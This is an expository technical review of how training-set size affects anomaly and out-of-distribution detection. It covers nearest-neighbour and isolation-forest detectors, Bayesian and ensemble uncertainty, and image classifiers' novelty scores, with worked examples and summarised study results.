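The three detectors had similar errors at their best sample sizes. iNNE was the best on four datasets, tied on two and worse on two. The detectors differed mainly in how much data they needed. On average, aNNE's best samples were about five times as large as iNNE's, and kNN needed about four times as many examples in total as iNNE.

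The exception was the Smtp dataset, where all three detectors did best at the largest sample size. Its anomalies lie very close to clusters of normal examples, so a detector needs a detailed picture of the normal region to separate them. Ting and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, then moving all the anomalies outward by up to 0.2 in two of the features. Errors fell for all three detectors. iNNE's best sample size dropped from 1,000 to 150, while aNNE and kNN still did best at the maximum. The share of anomalies had not changed, so the best size depends on where the anomalies lie as well as how common they are.

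Other tests used ALOI, a dataset with 900 clusters of normal examples. With ten of those clusters, raising the number of anomalies from 25 to 553 increased the error and reduced the best sample size. Doubling the number of normal examples while keeping the anomalies fixed reduced the error. Both results are consistent with contamination doing harm. However, the training data for all eight datasets contained anomalies, so the experiments cannot show how much of the decline would remain without them.

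Adding new kinds of normal examples had a different effect from adding more of the same kind. When Ting and colleagues increased the number of normal clusters from 10 to 900, all three detectors made more errors, even though anomalies were a smaller share of the data. The new clusters were scattered among the anomalies and left less empty space around each anomaly. The best sample size also increased, which Ting and colleagues attribute to the larger share of normal examples.

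The best size can be hard to find without labelled anomalies. *A Vision Inspired Neural Network for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Unordered Data* (2022) found that AUROC changed with sample size in different ways on different datasets, so its detector combines samples of many sizes. Sampling a fixed share of the dataset does not solve the problem either. *Mass Distribution versus Density Distribution in the Context of Clustering* (2026) found that the best sample for its clustering method depended on the shape of the data, and that a larger sample did not help and could make the clusters worse. Ting and colleagues cite work in which an ensemble of nearest-neighbour detectors needed samples of no more than 16 on 13 of 15 real datasets, some with millions of examples.

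### Why isolation forests use 256 examples

Earlier work on isolation forests, another kind of anomaly detector, had already shown that small samples can work well. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random point and repeats this until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Anomalies usually need fewer splits than normal examples, so an example's novelty score depends on its average number of splits across the trees. In the original 2008 work by Liu, Ting and Zhou, a forest had 100 trees, each trained on only 256 examples. On a dataset of more than half a million examples, the forest ranked almost all the anomalies at the top.

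Small samples help prevent masking, in which anomalies hide one another. Suppose 1% of 500,000 records are anomalies and they form one tight cluster. Once a tree grown on all the data has split off the cluster, it needs about 16 more splits on average to separate one of the 5,000 anomalies from the others. A lone normal record at the edge of the data may take fewer splits to isolate, so it would look more anomalous. A sample of 256 records contains only about three of the anomalies, and separating one from the other two takes fewer than two splits on average.

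Small samples also help with swamping, in which the isolation forest flags normal examples as anomalies. When many normal records lie close to the anomalies, a tree needs more splits to separate the two groups, and their scores become harder to tell apart. Sampling leaves fewer normal records near the anomalies. Masking is a form of the contamination problem, and swamping resembles the loss of distance between anomalies and their normal neighbours.

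### Theory in which more data helps

In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) proved that some nearest-neighbour detectors become more reliable as the sample grows, even if it contains anomalies. These detectors use the k nearest stored examples instead of one. The result requires k to be a fixed share of the sample, larger than the share of anomalies.

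If k is too small, the detector can miss a tight cluster of anomalies, because all k nearest neighbours of each anomaly may be other anomalies. If k is larger than the number of anomalies, some of each anomaly's neighbours must be normal examples, which are further away. The table shows what happens when 1% of the data are anomalies. The third column follows the rule that Ting and colleagues used for kNN, and the last follows the 3% rule that Gu and colleagues used in some of their tests.

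| Examples stored | Anomalies among them | k as the square root of the sample | k as 3% of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 3,000 |

With the square-root rule, k is larger than the number of anomalies in the smallest sample but smaller than the number in the largest. The condition therefore stops holding at about 10,000 examples, even though the data are otherwise the same. This could explain why kNN got worse with more data in Ting and colleagues' experiments, at least where the anomalies formed clusters. With the 3% rule, the condition holds at every size.

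Gu and colleagues also assume that the normal and anomalous regions are separate and that normal examples become denser away from the edge of their region. Under these assumptions, the detector will very probably score every anomaly above every normal example that lies deep enough inside the normal region, and make mistakes only near the edge. The gap between the measured distances and their ideal values shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the sample size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples makes it about eight times smaller.

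According to Ting and colleagues, Aggarwal and Sathe argued that if k is a fixed share of the sample, kNN should only improve with more data. Ting and colleagues objected that this argument was based on errors in estimating density, which are different from errors in detecting anomalies. Gu and colleagues' later guarantee is about detection itself, and it supports using a fixed share if the share is large enough.

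In 2016, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, took a different approach that also covers the idea behind isolation forests. Their detector counts how many training examples fall into each of a set of regions, such as boxes. It flags an input if any region containing it holds unusually few examples for its size. They proved that the detector will very probably flag every input in a region below a chosen rarity threshold and accept every input whose regions are all clearly above it. For a finite set of H regions, it is enough to have:

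N ≥ (2 / (t²u²)) × ln(2H/δ)

Here t is the margin allowed around the threshold, u is the smallest share of the space that any region covers, and δ is the chance of failure. With t = 0.2, u = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a thousand regions require about 2,100 examples and a million require about 3,500. Monitoring a thousand times as many regions therefore requires only 65% more data.

More data makes this guarantee stronger, even if the training set contains anomalies, but the guarantee covers only rare inputs. If fraudulent transactions form a dense cluster, they are not rare in this sense, and a detector would accept them even if its estimates were perfect. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Ting and colleagues, who measured whether detectors found inputs already labelled as anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that performance levelled off with surprisingly small training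 sets, so both papers suggest that a detector may not need much data.

### A benchmark with clean training data

A more recent experiment tested kNN without contamination. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compared 14 detectors on simulated machine data. The researchers knew the exact distributions of healthy and faulty examples, so they could also calculate an ideal detector's scores. In the main tests, 0.5% of the training examples were faulty. The researchers removed these before training kNN and the other detectors that do not use labels.

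The table gives the range of AUROC for kNN that covers the middle 95% of simulations.

| Training examples | Two features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.974–0.984 | 0.954–0.975 |
| 2,000 | 0.979–0.985 | 0.965–0.975 |
| 5,000 | 0.980–0.985 | 0.968–0.974 |
| 10,000 | 0.981–0.985 | 0.969–0.974 |
| Ideal detector | 0.989–0.991 | 0.990–0.991 |

kNN's worst results improved and its best hardly changed, so it moved somewhat closer to the ideal detector, with no sign of a substantial decline. The cluster-based detector CBLOF also improved with ten features, but got slightly worse with two. In further tests that varied the numbers of healthy and faulty examples separately, extra healthy examples made little difference. Detectors that use labels improved much more in the main tests, mostly because a larger training set contained more faulty examples.

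These results suggest that contamination matters more than shrinking distances, but they are only partly comparable with those of Ting and colleagues. Wheat and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose k from a range of 3 to 15% of the training set, so k could grow with the data. Their smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so they could not tell whether a detector with 16 or 100 examples would have done better.

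### Scores that shrink as the dataset grows

Some novelty scores shrink as the dataset grows, even when the input is just as unfamiliar. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) scores an image by how much adding it to a class would increase that class's diversity, which depends on how similar the images' internal features are. One new image makes up about 1% of a class that had 100 images but only 0.1% of a class that had 1,000, so its effect on diversity is about ten times smaller in the larger class.

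For a large class of N images, their approximate formula for the score simplifies to:

score ≈ (2/N) × (1 − a/λ)

λ measures how strongly the class's features line up in one main direction, and a measures how closely the new image's features match that direction. With λ = 0.8, an image that does not match at all (a = 0) scores 0.020 in a class of 100 and 0.002 in a class of 1,000. An alarm set at 0.01 would catch it in the smaller class and miss it in the larger one.

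Pasarkar and Dieng therefore multiply the score by N, which gives about 2 in both cases. If every class had the same number of images, this would not change the ranking within a class, so the main benefit would be that an old alarm threshold would still work after the dataset grew. If class sizes differ, it can also improve the ranking, because the final score adds up results from several classes, and small classes would otherwise have too much influence.

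After this correction, the detector needed very little data. On ImageNet, its average AUROC across three classifiers was 0.890 with 1% of the training images and 0.886 with all of them, a difference well within the uncertainty of the results. The classifiers were still trained on the full dataset, so this shows only that the detector could work with a small reference sample.

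## Bayesian models and ensembles: uncertainty that shrinks everywhere

In a Bayesian model, more data narrows the range of parameter values that fit. This narrowing affects every prediction, including those about inputs unlike anything in the training data. Many researchers have proposed using the model's uncertainty about its parameters to recognise such inputs. Li and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods and ensembles therefore get worse at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones as familiar examples accumulate.

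### Keeping many models instead of one

An ordinary network ends its training with a single value for each parameter. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over all the possible values, and it updates this distribution with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is one complete setting of the parameters and D is the training data. The prior, p(θ), is how plausible that setting was before any data, and p(D | θ) is how well the setting predicts the data. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior. To classify a photograph, the model averages the predictions of all the settings, weighting each by its posterior probability.

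Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large network, so researchers use several approximations. A Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting parameters and centres a bell curve on them. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction, perhaps 30 times, with different random units of the network switched off each time. A deep ensemble trains several networks, often five or ten, from different random starting values and treats them as samples from the posterior. Its members are usually trained on the same data, so they differ only through the randomness of training.

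### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

The usual measure of uncertainty here is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.08 bits. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each member's prediction) + I(label; parameters)

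The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if we knew the right parameters. The rest is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which measures how much the members disagree and serves as the epistemic part. The table gives the split, in bits, for a two-member cat-and-dog ensemble.

| Input | "Cat" probability from each member | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
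|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Photograph too blurred to tell | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aeroplane, members disagree | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Aeroplane, both members answer "dog" | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Mutual information, unlike total entropy, can distinguish the blurred photograph from the aeroplane on which the members disagree, so people proposed it as a novelty score. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, states the usual expectation that epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it.

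The score misses the aeroplane if both members confidently call it a dog. It can also miss the aeroplane when the members respond sensibly. In an informal note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) asked what happens when the members get better at spreading probability evenly over the classes for unfamiliar inputs. Each member would then output 0.5 for the aeroplane, so their disagreement would be zero and the score would not separate the aeroplane from the blurred photograph.

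### A straight line far from its data

The simplest Bayesian model that shows the shrinkage is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, with noise of standard deviation 1 added to each observation. The prior is flat, so every slope w is equally plausible at first. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so they have mean 0 and variance 1.

After n examples, the posterior for w is a bell curve with variance 1/Σx², or about 1/n. The model's prediction at x is wx, so its uncertainty about the line there, as a standard deviation, is:

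|x| / √n

| Training examples | Uncertainty at x = 1 | Uncertainty at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

(Letting the line have an intercept as well changes the figures at x = 10 by less than 1%.)

No training example lies near x = 10. Suppose the true curve follows y = x as far as x = 2 and is flat from there on. The fitted line gives about 10 at x = 10, where the true value is 2. This error of 8 is 8 standard deviations with 100 examples and 80 with 10,000. The extra data makes the model ten times as confident without reducing the error. No check on the training data would reveal the problem, because the curve is straight there. In terms of the two-button machine, the model assumes that the buttons are wired together, so each press of the left one seems to give information about the right one.

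However, the model can still rank inputs by novelty. Its uncertainty at 10 is ten times its uncertainty at 1 for any n, so AUROC stays at 1 and only the alarm threshold needs resetting.

The same shrinkage occurs in neural networks. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Flow*, 2026) trained a Bayesian network to learn a simple two-dimensional probability density from between 125 and 512,000 examples. Its median uncertainty fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. They also trained a separate network to predict the size of the errors that more data would not remove, and its median estimate stayed constant. But that network learned the errors by comparison with the true density, and in a region with no data there is usually nothing to compare with.

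### What the model assumes about empty regions

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that puts its prior directly on curves. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the curve's values at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

This kernel is local, because the correlation fades as the inputs move apart, over a distance set by ℓ. Before any data arrives, the uncertainty is 1 everywhere. Afterwards, the variance at x = 10 is:

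1 − kᵀ(K + I)⁻¹k

Here k lists the correlations between the curve's value at 10 and its values at the training inputs, K holds the correlations among the training inputs, and I represents the noise. The closest training input is 8.27 away, so its correlation is about 10⁻¹⁵ when ℓ = 1. Even 10,000 examples reduce the variance at 10 by less than 10⁻²⁵, so the uncertainty there stays at 1.

The straight line is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel proportional to x × x′. Both models apply Bayes' rule exactly to the same data, but they make different assumptions about regions without data. Under the linear kernel, knowing the curve near 1 is enough to predict it at 10, while under the local kernel it gives almost no information about that point. So whether uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs shrinks with more data depends on the model's assumptions.

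A local kernel has drawbacks too. It doesn't extrapolate, even when the true curve continues in a straight line. It also needs a value for ℓ, and people often choose the one that best fits the data. When the data look straight, that value tends to be large, which brings the shrinkage back.

One recent comparison suggests that the extra uncertainty can be useful. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the members of its ensembles made very similar predictions and still agreed under covariate shift, even though their errors grew. On one dataset, PEMS, a Gaussian process had much more epistemic uncertainty than the ensembles and gave better probabilistic predictions.

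### An image classifier with a Bayesian last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is usually linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so it resembles the straight line more than the local kernel. Li and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer, with a Laplace approximation, to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they increased the number of training examples, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of the single best-fitting model.

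A small example shows how the ranking itself can fail. A hypothetical classifier has two classes, and its confidence depends on the difference d between their scores. For a familiar photograph, the posterior for d has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 10/√n. A novel photograph has features further along the direction that separates the classes, so its posterior has a mean of 6, but its standard deviation is 60/√n. The model averages 1/(1 + e^−d) over each posterior to get its confidence.

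| Training examples | Confidence on the familiar photograph | Confidence on the novel photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.972 | 0.831 |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| 10,000 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| Single best-fitting model | 0.982 | 0.998 |

With 100 training examples, the wide posterior lowers the model's confidence on the novel photograph enough to show that it is unfamiliar. With 1,000, the model is more confident about the novel photograph than about the familiar one, so no confidence threshold can accept the familiar one and reject the novel one. Mutual information would still rank the two correctly. At 10,000 examples it is about six times as high for the novel photograph, although both values are below 0.001 bits. The failure in this example therefore comes from using the confidence of the averaged prediction, which the epistemic part influences less and less as it shrinks.

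Li and colleagues also argue more generally that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior would collapse to a single setting and epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere. If epistemic uncertainty measured novelty, no input would then be novel, which is absurd. Epistemic uncertainty and novelty are therefore different, but uncertainty may still help detect novel inputs, because a score can shrink towards zero and still rank inputs perfectly at every finite n, as in the straight-line example. The argument also requires the data to determine the model's behaviour everywhere, which they do not in a Gaussian process with a local kernel.

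### Harm, or the loss of an advantage?

As data grows, the Bayesian model in the experiment by Li and colleagues ends up behaving like an ordinary classifier. In one sense, then, extra data only removed the Bayesian layer's advantage over an ordinary classifier, but detection still got worse for a developer who relied on that layer when data was scarce. Li and colleagues also kept the features fixed, so extra data could not improve them. When the whole network trains on the extra data, the ordinary classifier may itself get better at detection.

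In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found this with handwritten digits. They trained a Bayesian network and an ordinary one from scratch on more and more examples of the same ten digits. The table gives the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing.

| Training images | Bayesian network, mutual information | Ordinary network, entropy |
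|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.816 | 0.524 |
| 1,000 | 0.840 | 0.680 |
| 5,000 | 0.938 | 0.793 |

Both networks improved, though the Bayesian network's lead shrank from 0.29 to about 0.15. Mutual information also improved at each step on the other three unfamiliar collections, which contained letters and characters. The ordinary network was more erratic. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, its AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.86 and then fell to 0.72.

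So the Bayesian advantage can shrink without detection getting worse. But Raina and Schmah stopped at 5,000 images, so detection could still get worse at larger sizes.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the amount of data and the size of the network together. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall as training data grows and to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. They also expected it to rise with the number of parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways.

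They tested networks with two hidden layers. The largest had 64 times as many units per layer as the smallest. For each size they used an ensemble of ten networks and, separately, Monte Carlo dropout. The training sets ranged from 240 to 48,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and from 200 to 40,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10.

On the digits, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but also with larger networks. On the photographs, it was low in large networks trained on little data, where in theory it should be highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

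They then used the photograph models to detect house numbers from street-view images. The effect of more data depended on the size of the network:

| | Little training data | Much training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | Not clearly below chance | Below chance |
| Large networks | Below chance | Above chance |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the house numbers tended to have less epistemic uncertainty than the familiar photographs. Adding data led to this reversal in small networks, the kind of harm Li and colleagues predict, but removed it in large ones. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why small networks failed when trained on a lot of data, though they ruled out a chance artefact.

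The models for photographs were weak, with accuracies of at most about 60%. Fellaji and Pennerath write that detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data, but the ensembles' AUROC stayed roughly between 0.4 and 0.6 throughout. On the digits, unfamiliar inputs had higher average uncertainty than familiar ones at every combination of sizes.

### Large networks as hidden ensembles

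In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) offers an explanation for the drop in uncertainty as networks grow. Suppose we train 24 networks and divide them into groups, each of which outputs the average of its members' predictions. If each group contains one network, the groups disagree as much as the networks do, but with two groups of 12, averaging cancels much of the disagreement and the groups nearly agree. As the groups get larger, the mutual information between the label and the choice of group goes to zero. The networks within each group still disagree, since the total disagreement is exactly the sum of a part between groups and a part within them, but a score computed only from the groups' outputs misses the part within them.

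Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew, their disagreement about house numbers collapsed, and AUROC slowly declined. On a toy problem, ten random forests also disagreed less with one another when each contained more trees.

Kirsch's hypothesis is that a wide network is already an ensemble, since each layer combines the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch took one wide network trained on digits and searched it for ten different sub-networks that still classified well. These sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did, but their total entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. Kirsch says the results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

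Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse detection. Kirsch also trained ensembles of ten networks of different widths on the digits and tested them on pictures of clothing.

| Width of network | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Uncertainty about the clothing halved, but uncertainty about the digits fell by three quarters, so the two became slightly easier to separate. Here Kirsch increased only the size of the model, so the table doesn't show what more data would do.

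*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared methods for labelling regions of an image and found that epistemic uncertainty was far smaller than aleatoric uncertainty for nearly all of them. Ensembles had this problem to a lesser degree and were the best at detecting unfamiliar images.

In language models, the uncertainty an ensemble can detect may shrink more slowly than the total avoidable error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured this uncertainty as the part of a model's avoidable error that disappears when several models are averaged. It fell slowly as models grew, while the total avoidable error fell faster, so ensembles captured a growing share of that error. Beyond a moderate amount of training, more training changed this uncertainty very little.

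### Extra images in NovelCraft

In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) directly tested how adding training data affects an ensemble. Their images come from a version of the video game Minecraft in which a software agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. The training images cover five normal versions of the game world, and most of the novel test images contain an object absent from the training images, such as a jukebox or a cake. They trained an ensemble of five networks first on about 7,000 images and then with 125,636 more. They scored an image as more novel when the ensemble's averaged prediction was less confident.

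Feeney and colleagues measured AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged images that are novel, and recall is the share of novel images that the detector flags. The researchers weighted the test so that a quarter of the images were novel, which means random guessing would score 0.25 on AUPRC.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
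|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.589 | 0.554 | 0.414 | 0.621 |
| NDCC (distance between features) | 0.806 | 0.745 | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| ODIN (rescaled confidence) | 0.655 | 0.705 | 0.304 | 0.383 |
| Autoencoder (error in redrawing the image) | 0.575 | 0.689 | 0.389 | 0.436 |

The ensemble got worse on AUROC and much better on AUPRC. This can happen because AUPRC gives more weight to the images at the top of the novelty ranking. More data could make the top-ranked images more likely to be novel while moving other novel images down among the familiar ones.

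But the rise in AUPRC may be partly an artefact. To catch 95% of the novel images, the ensemble had to flag every familiar image, both before and after the extra training. This suggests that many images had exactly the same score, perhaps because the confidence had rounded to 1. Ties like these leave a long gap between points on the precision-recall curve. A straight line across the gap, from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.25 at full recall, has an area of 0.625 beneath it, close to the ensemble's AUPRC of 0.621.

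The experiment is also a poor test of the theory about shrinking epistemic uncertainty. All the extra images came from one of the five normal versions, so the training set became very unbalanced as well as larger. The score was the confidence of the averaged prediction, so we can't tell from the result whether disagreement among the ensemble's members became more or less useful.

### What disagreement leaves out

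Even an exact posterior covers only the models the developer allowed. In the straight-line example, the error of 8 at x = 10 comes from assuming a line, and the posterior over slopes includes no uncertainty about that assumption. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. Variance is the spread of fitted models around their average.

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues that current methods miss the bias, and that many capture only the variance due to randomness in training, not the variance due to which dataset was drawn. A deep ensemble whose members share a dataset is an example. When bias is large, these methods can also attribute it to noise in the data, which makes their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty too high.

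*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that the spread of a well-calibrated set of models cannot include bias, but disputes that epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be estimated. It argues that such models can be trusted locally if their estimates of epistemic uncertainty are calibrated. This condition is hard to meet for novel classes, because checking calibration requires labelled examples and a novel class has none.

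A separate objection is that epistemic uncertainty is about an input's label, not whether the input is novel. *Position*, the 2026 critique of uncertainty measures cited earlier, took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of familiar photographs and house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the photographs. Of the scores used to decide which images to reject, epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results, behind aleatoric uncertainty and the model's ordinary confidence.

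Raina and Schmah saw something similar when they trained a Bayesian network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Mutual information detected photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.608, compared with 0.934 for total entropy. On the digits, the two scores were almost equal at that training size, so the usefulness of the epistemic part varies a good deal between datasets and models.

*Position* also points out that an ensemble's size limits how much its members can disagree. Five members disagree most when each is certain of a different class, which gives a disagreement of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Inputs that differ greatly in novelty could therefore all reach the same maximum. In practice, this limit probably matters less than the members' tendency to agree. In Fellaji and Pennerath's CIFAR-10 ensembles, average epistemic uncertainty on familiar photographs never rose much above a fifth of the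 maximum.

As a remedy, *Position* proposes estimating how likely the input is under the training distribution, which it calls domain uncertainty, and multiplying this by the probability of the label. In its test, weighting predictions by the true input density improved the choice of which images to reject. Nobody has that density for real photographs, and *Position* acknowledges that models trained to estimate it sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones.

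## Image classifiers: better accuracy, larger training sets and new classes

Most image classifiers are single networks with no posterior and no ensemble whose disagreement could be measured, so a novelty score has to be computed from the network's outputs or internal features. Better-trained classifiers often give better novelty scores, but the improvement depends on what the extra training added.

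### Reading novelty from outputs and from features

The network's earlier layers compute the features, which are numbers that respond to patterns such as fur or wheels. The class scores that go into softmax, called logits, are weighted sums of these features.

The simplest and most common novelty score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top prediction. This score doesn't show whether all the logits are low, so an alternative is the largest logit.

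Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. After training, the developer computes the average feature vector μ_c for each known class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within classes. An input with features z gets the score:

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal amount of variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5 within each class. An image that differs from the nearest class average by 10 on the first feature scores (10/5)² = 4. An image that differs by only 2 on the second feature scores (2/0.5)² = 16, so it counts as more unusual.

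### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from a different source. The maximum softmax probability measures the network's confidence in its choice among the known classes, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual. Both can therefore miss an unfamiliar image that has ordinary features and gets a confident label.

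Researchers trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was right about 95% of the time. They then tested it on photographs of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. A better distance formula would probably not have helped much, because the network had not learned the features that distinguish the two animals.

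In other cases, the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, but the distance formula also counts many irrelevant differences, which make it harder to detect. With networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to find the most useful directions in the features. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a developer needs examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the directions this way, and those that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

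Scores based on a network's outputs also have problems. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their labels is reasonable even though the images are familiar. The scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also label some unfamiliar images with very high confidence. On pictures of striped patterns, every output-based score performed at about chance level.

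Across 14 classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar images, FPR95 averaged 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and over 60% for the other output-based scores, so most of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

But a score can be useful even if it measures something else. Doctors use thermometers to help detect infection because fever and infection often occur together. Similarly, the usefulness of confidence or unusual features depends on how closely they are linked to novelty, and more training may or may not strengthen that link.

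Errors in test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found the same kind of gap between ordinary detectors and ones trained on labelled unfamiliar examples. But it also found that one benchmark's supposedly new classes included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Detecting what is missing

The familiarity hypothesis is one explanation for why output-based scores often work. It holds that a classifier detects new classes mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A photograph of a cat activates many of the features that count towards "cat". A new object usually activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so even the largest logit tends to be low.

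Experiments support this. In a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, familiar photographs strongly activated about ten features on average, while photographs from the other four activated about six. Researchers also traced why the photograph that another network rated as most novel had such a low maximum logit. Missing familiar features lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally respond to the absence of the known object lowered it by another 1.1, and everything else contributed less than 0.2.

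If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look new to the classifier. Researchers tested this by blurring the known objects in a set of photographs, and the AUROC for separating known from new classes fell from 0.671 to 0.540. The hypothesis also implies that a classifier will miss a new animal standing next to a dog, because the dog activates all the usual dog features and keeps the largest logit high.

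Networks also tend to confuse new classes with known ones that share many of their features, and to do so with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

Under this hypothesis, more training could help or hurt. It might make the features more specific to the known classes, so that fewer features respond to a new class. Or it might put more weight on features that the new class shares, which would also raise the logits for images of that class.

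### Does better accuracy bring better detection?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers more accurate on their known classes were also better at recognising new ones. They trained classifiers on some of the classes in several small datasets and tested them on the rest. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on new ones was 0.95. One might have expected the opposite, since a more accurate classifier could be more narrowly fitted to its known classes.

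They then tested many kinds of network on ImageNet, with two sets of 1,000 new classes. The correlation was 0.88 for new classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that were easier to tell apart from them. Among ResNets, which differ mainly in depth, it was 0.99 or higher on both sets.

Vaze and colleagues also improved accuracy deliberately, by training for longer and using stronger augmentation (showing the network altered copies of its training images), and detection improved too. With the largest logit as the score, these classifiers beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. These improvements came from the training method, and the differences among ResNets came mainly from their size, so neither result shows how collecting more photographs affects detection.

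Part of the link between accuracy and detection is simple arithmetic. AUROC averages over familiar images that the network classified correctly and ones that it got wrong. If a is the accuracy, then:

AUROC = a × AUROC_correct + (1 − a) × AUROC_wrong

A network is usually less confident about images it misclassifies, which makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that maximum softmax probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones with an average AUROC of 0.907, and from misclassified ones with an average of 0.677. If these figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% would raise overall AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. The increase would come from having fewer misclassified images to confuse with new classes, without the network getting any better at recognising those classes.

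That study mainly tested whether higher accuracy still improves detection when the network and its data stay the same. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, all trained on ImageNet. The versions differed in their training recipes, such as how the images were altered or whether the network first learned without labels. They applied 21 detection methods to each version and tested them on eight collections of unfamiliar images.

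Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the level of the standard recipe, and then declined slightly. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Every version used the same dataset, so sample size does not explain the pattern.

The rise came mostly from networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered to cause mistakes. This training lowers accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues link the later decline to recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images and their labels. These recipes raise accuracy but also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

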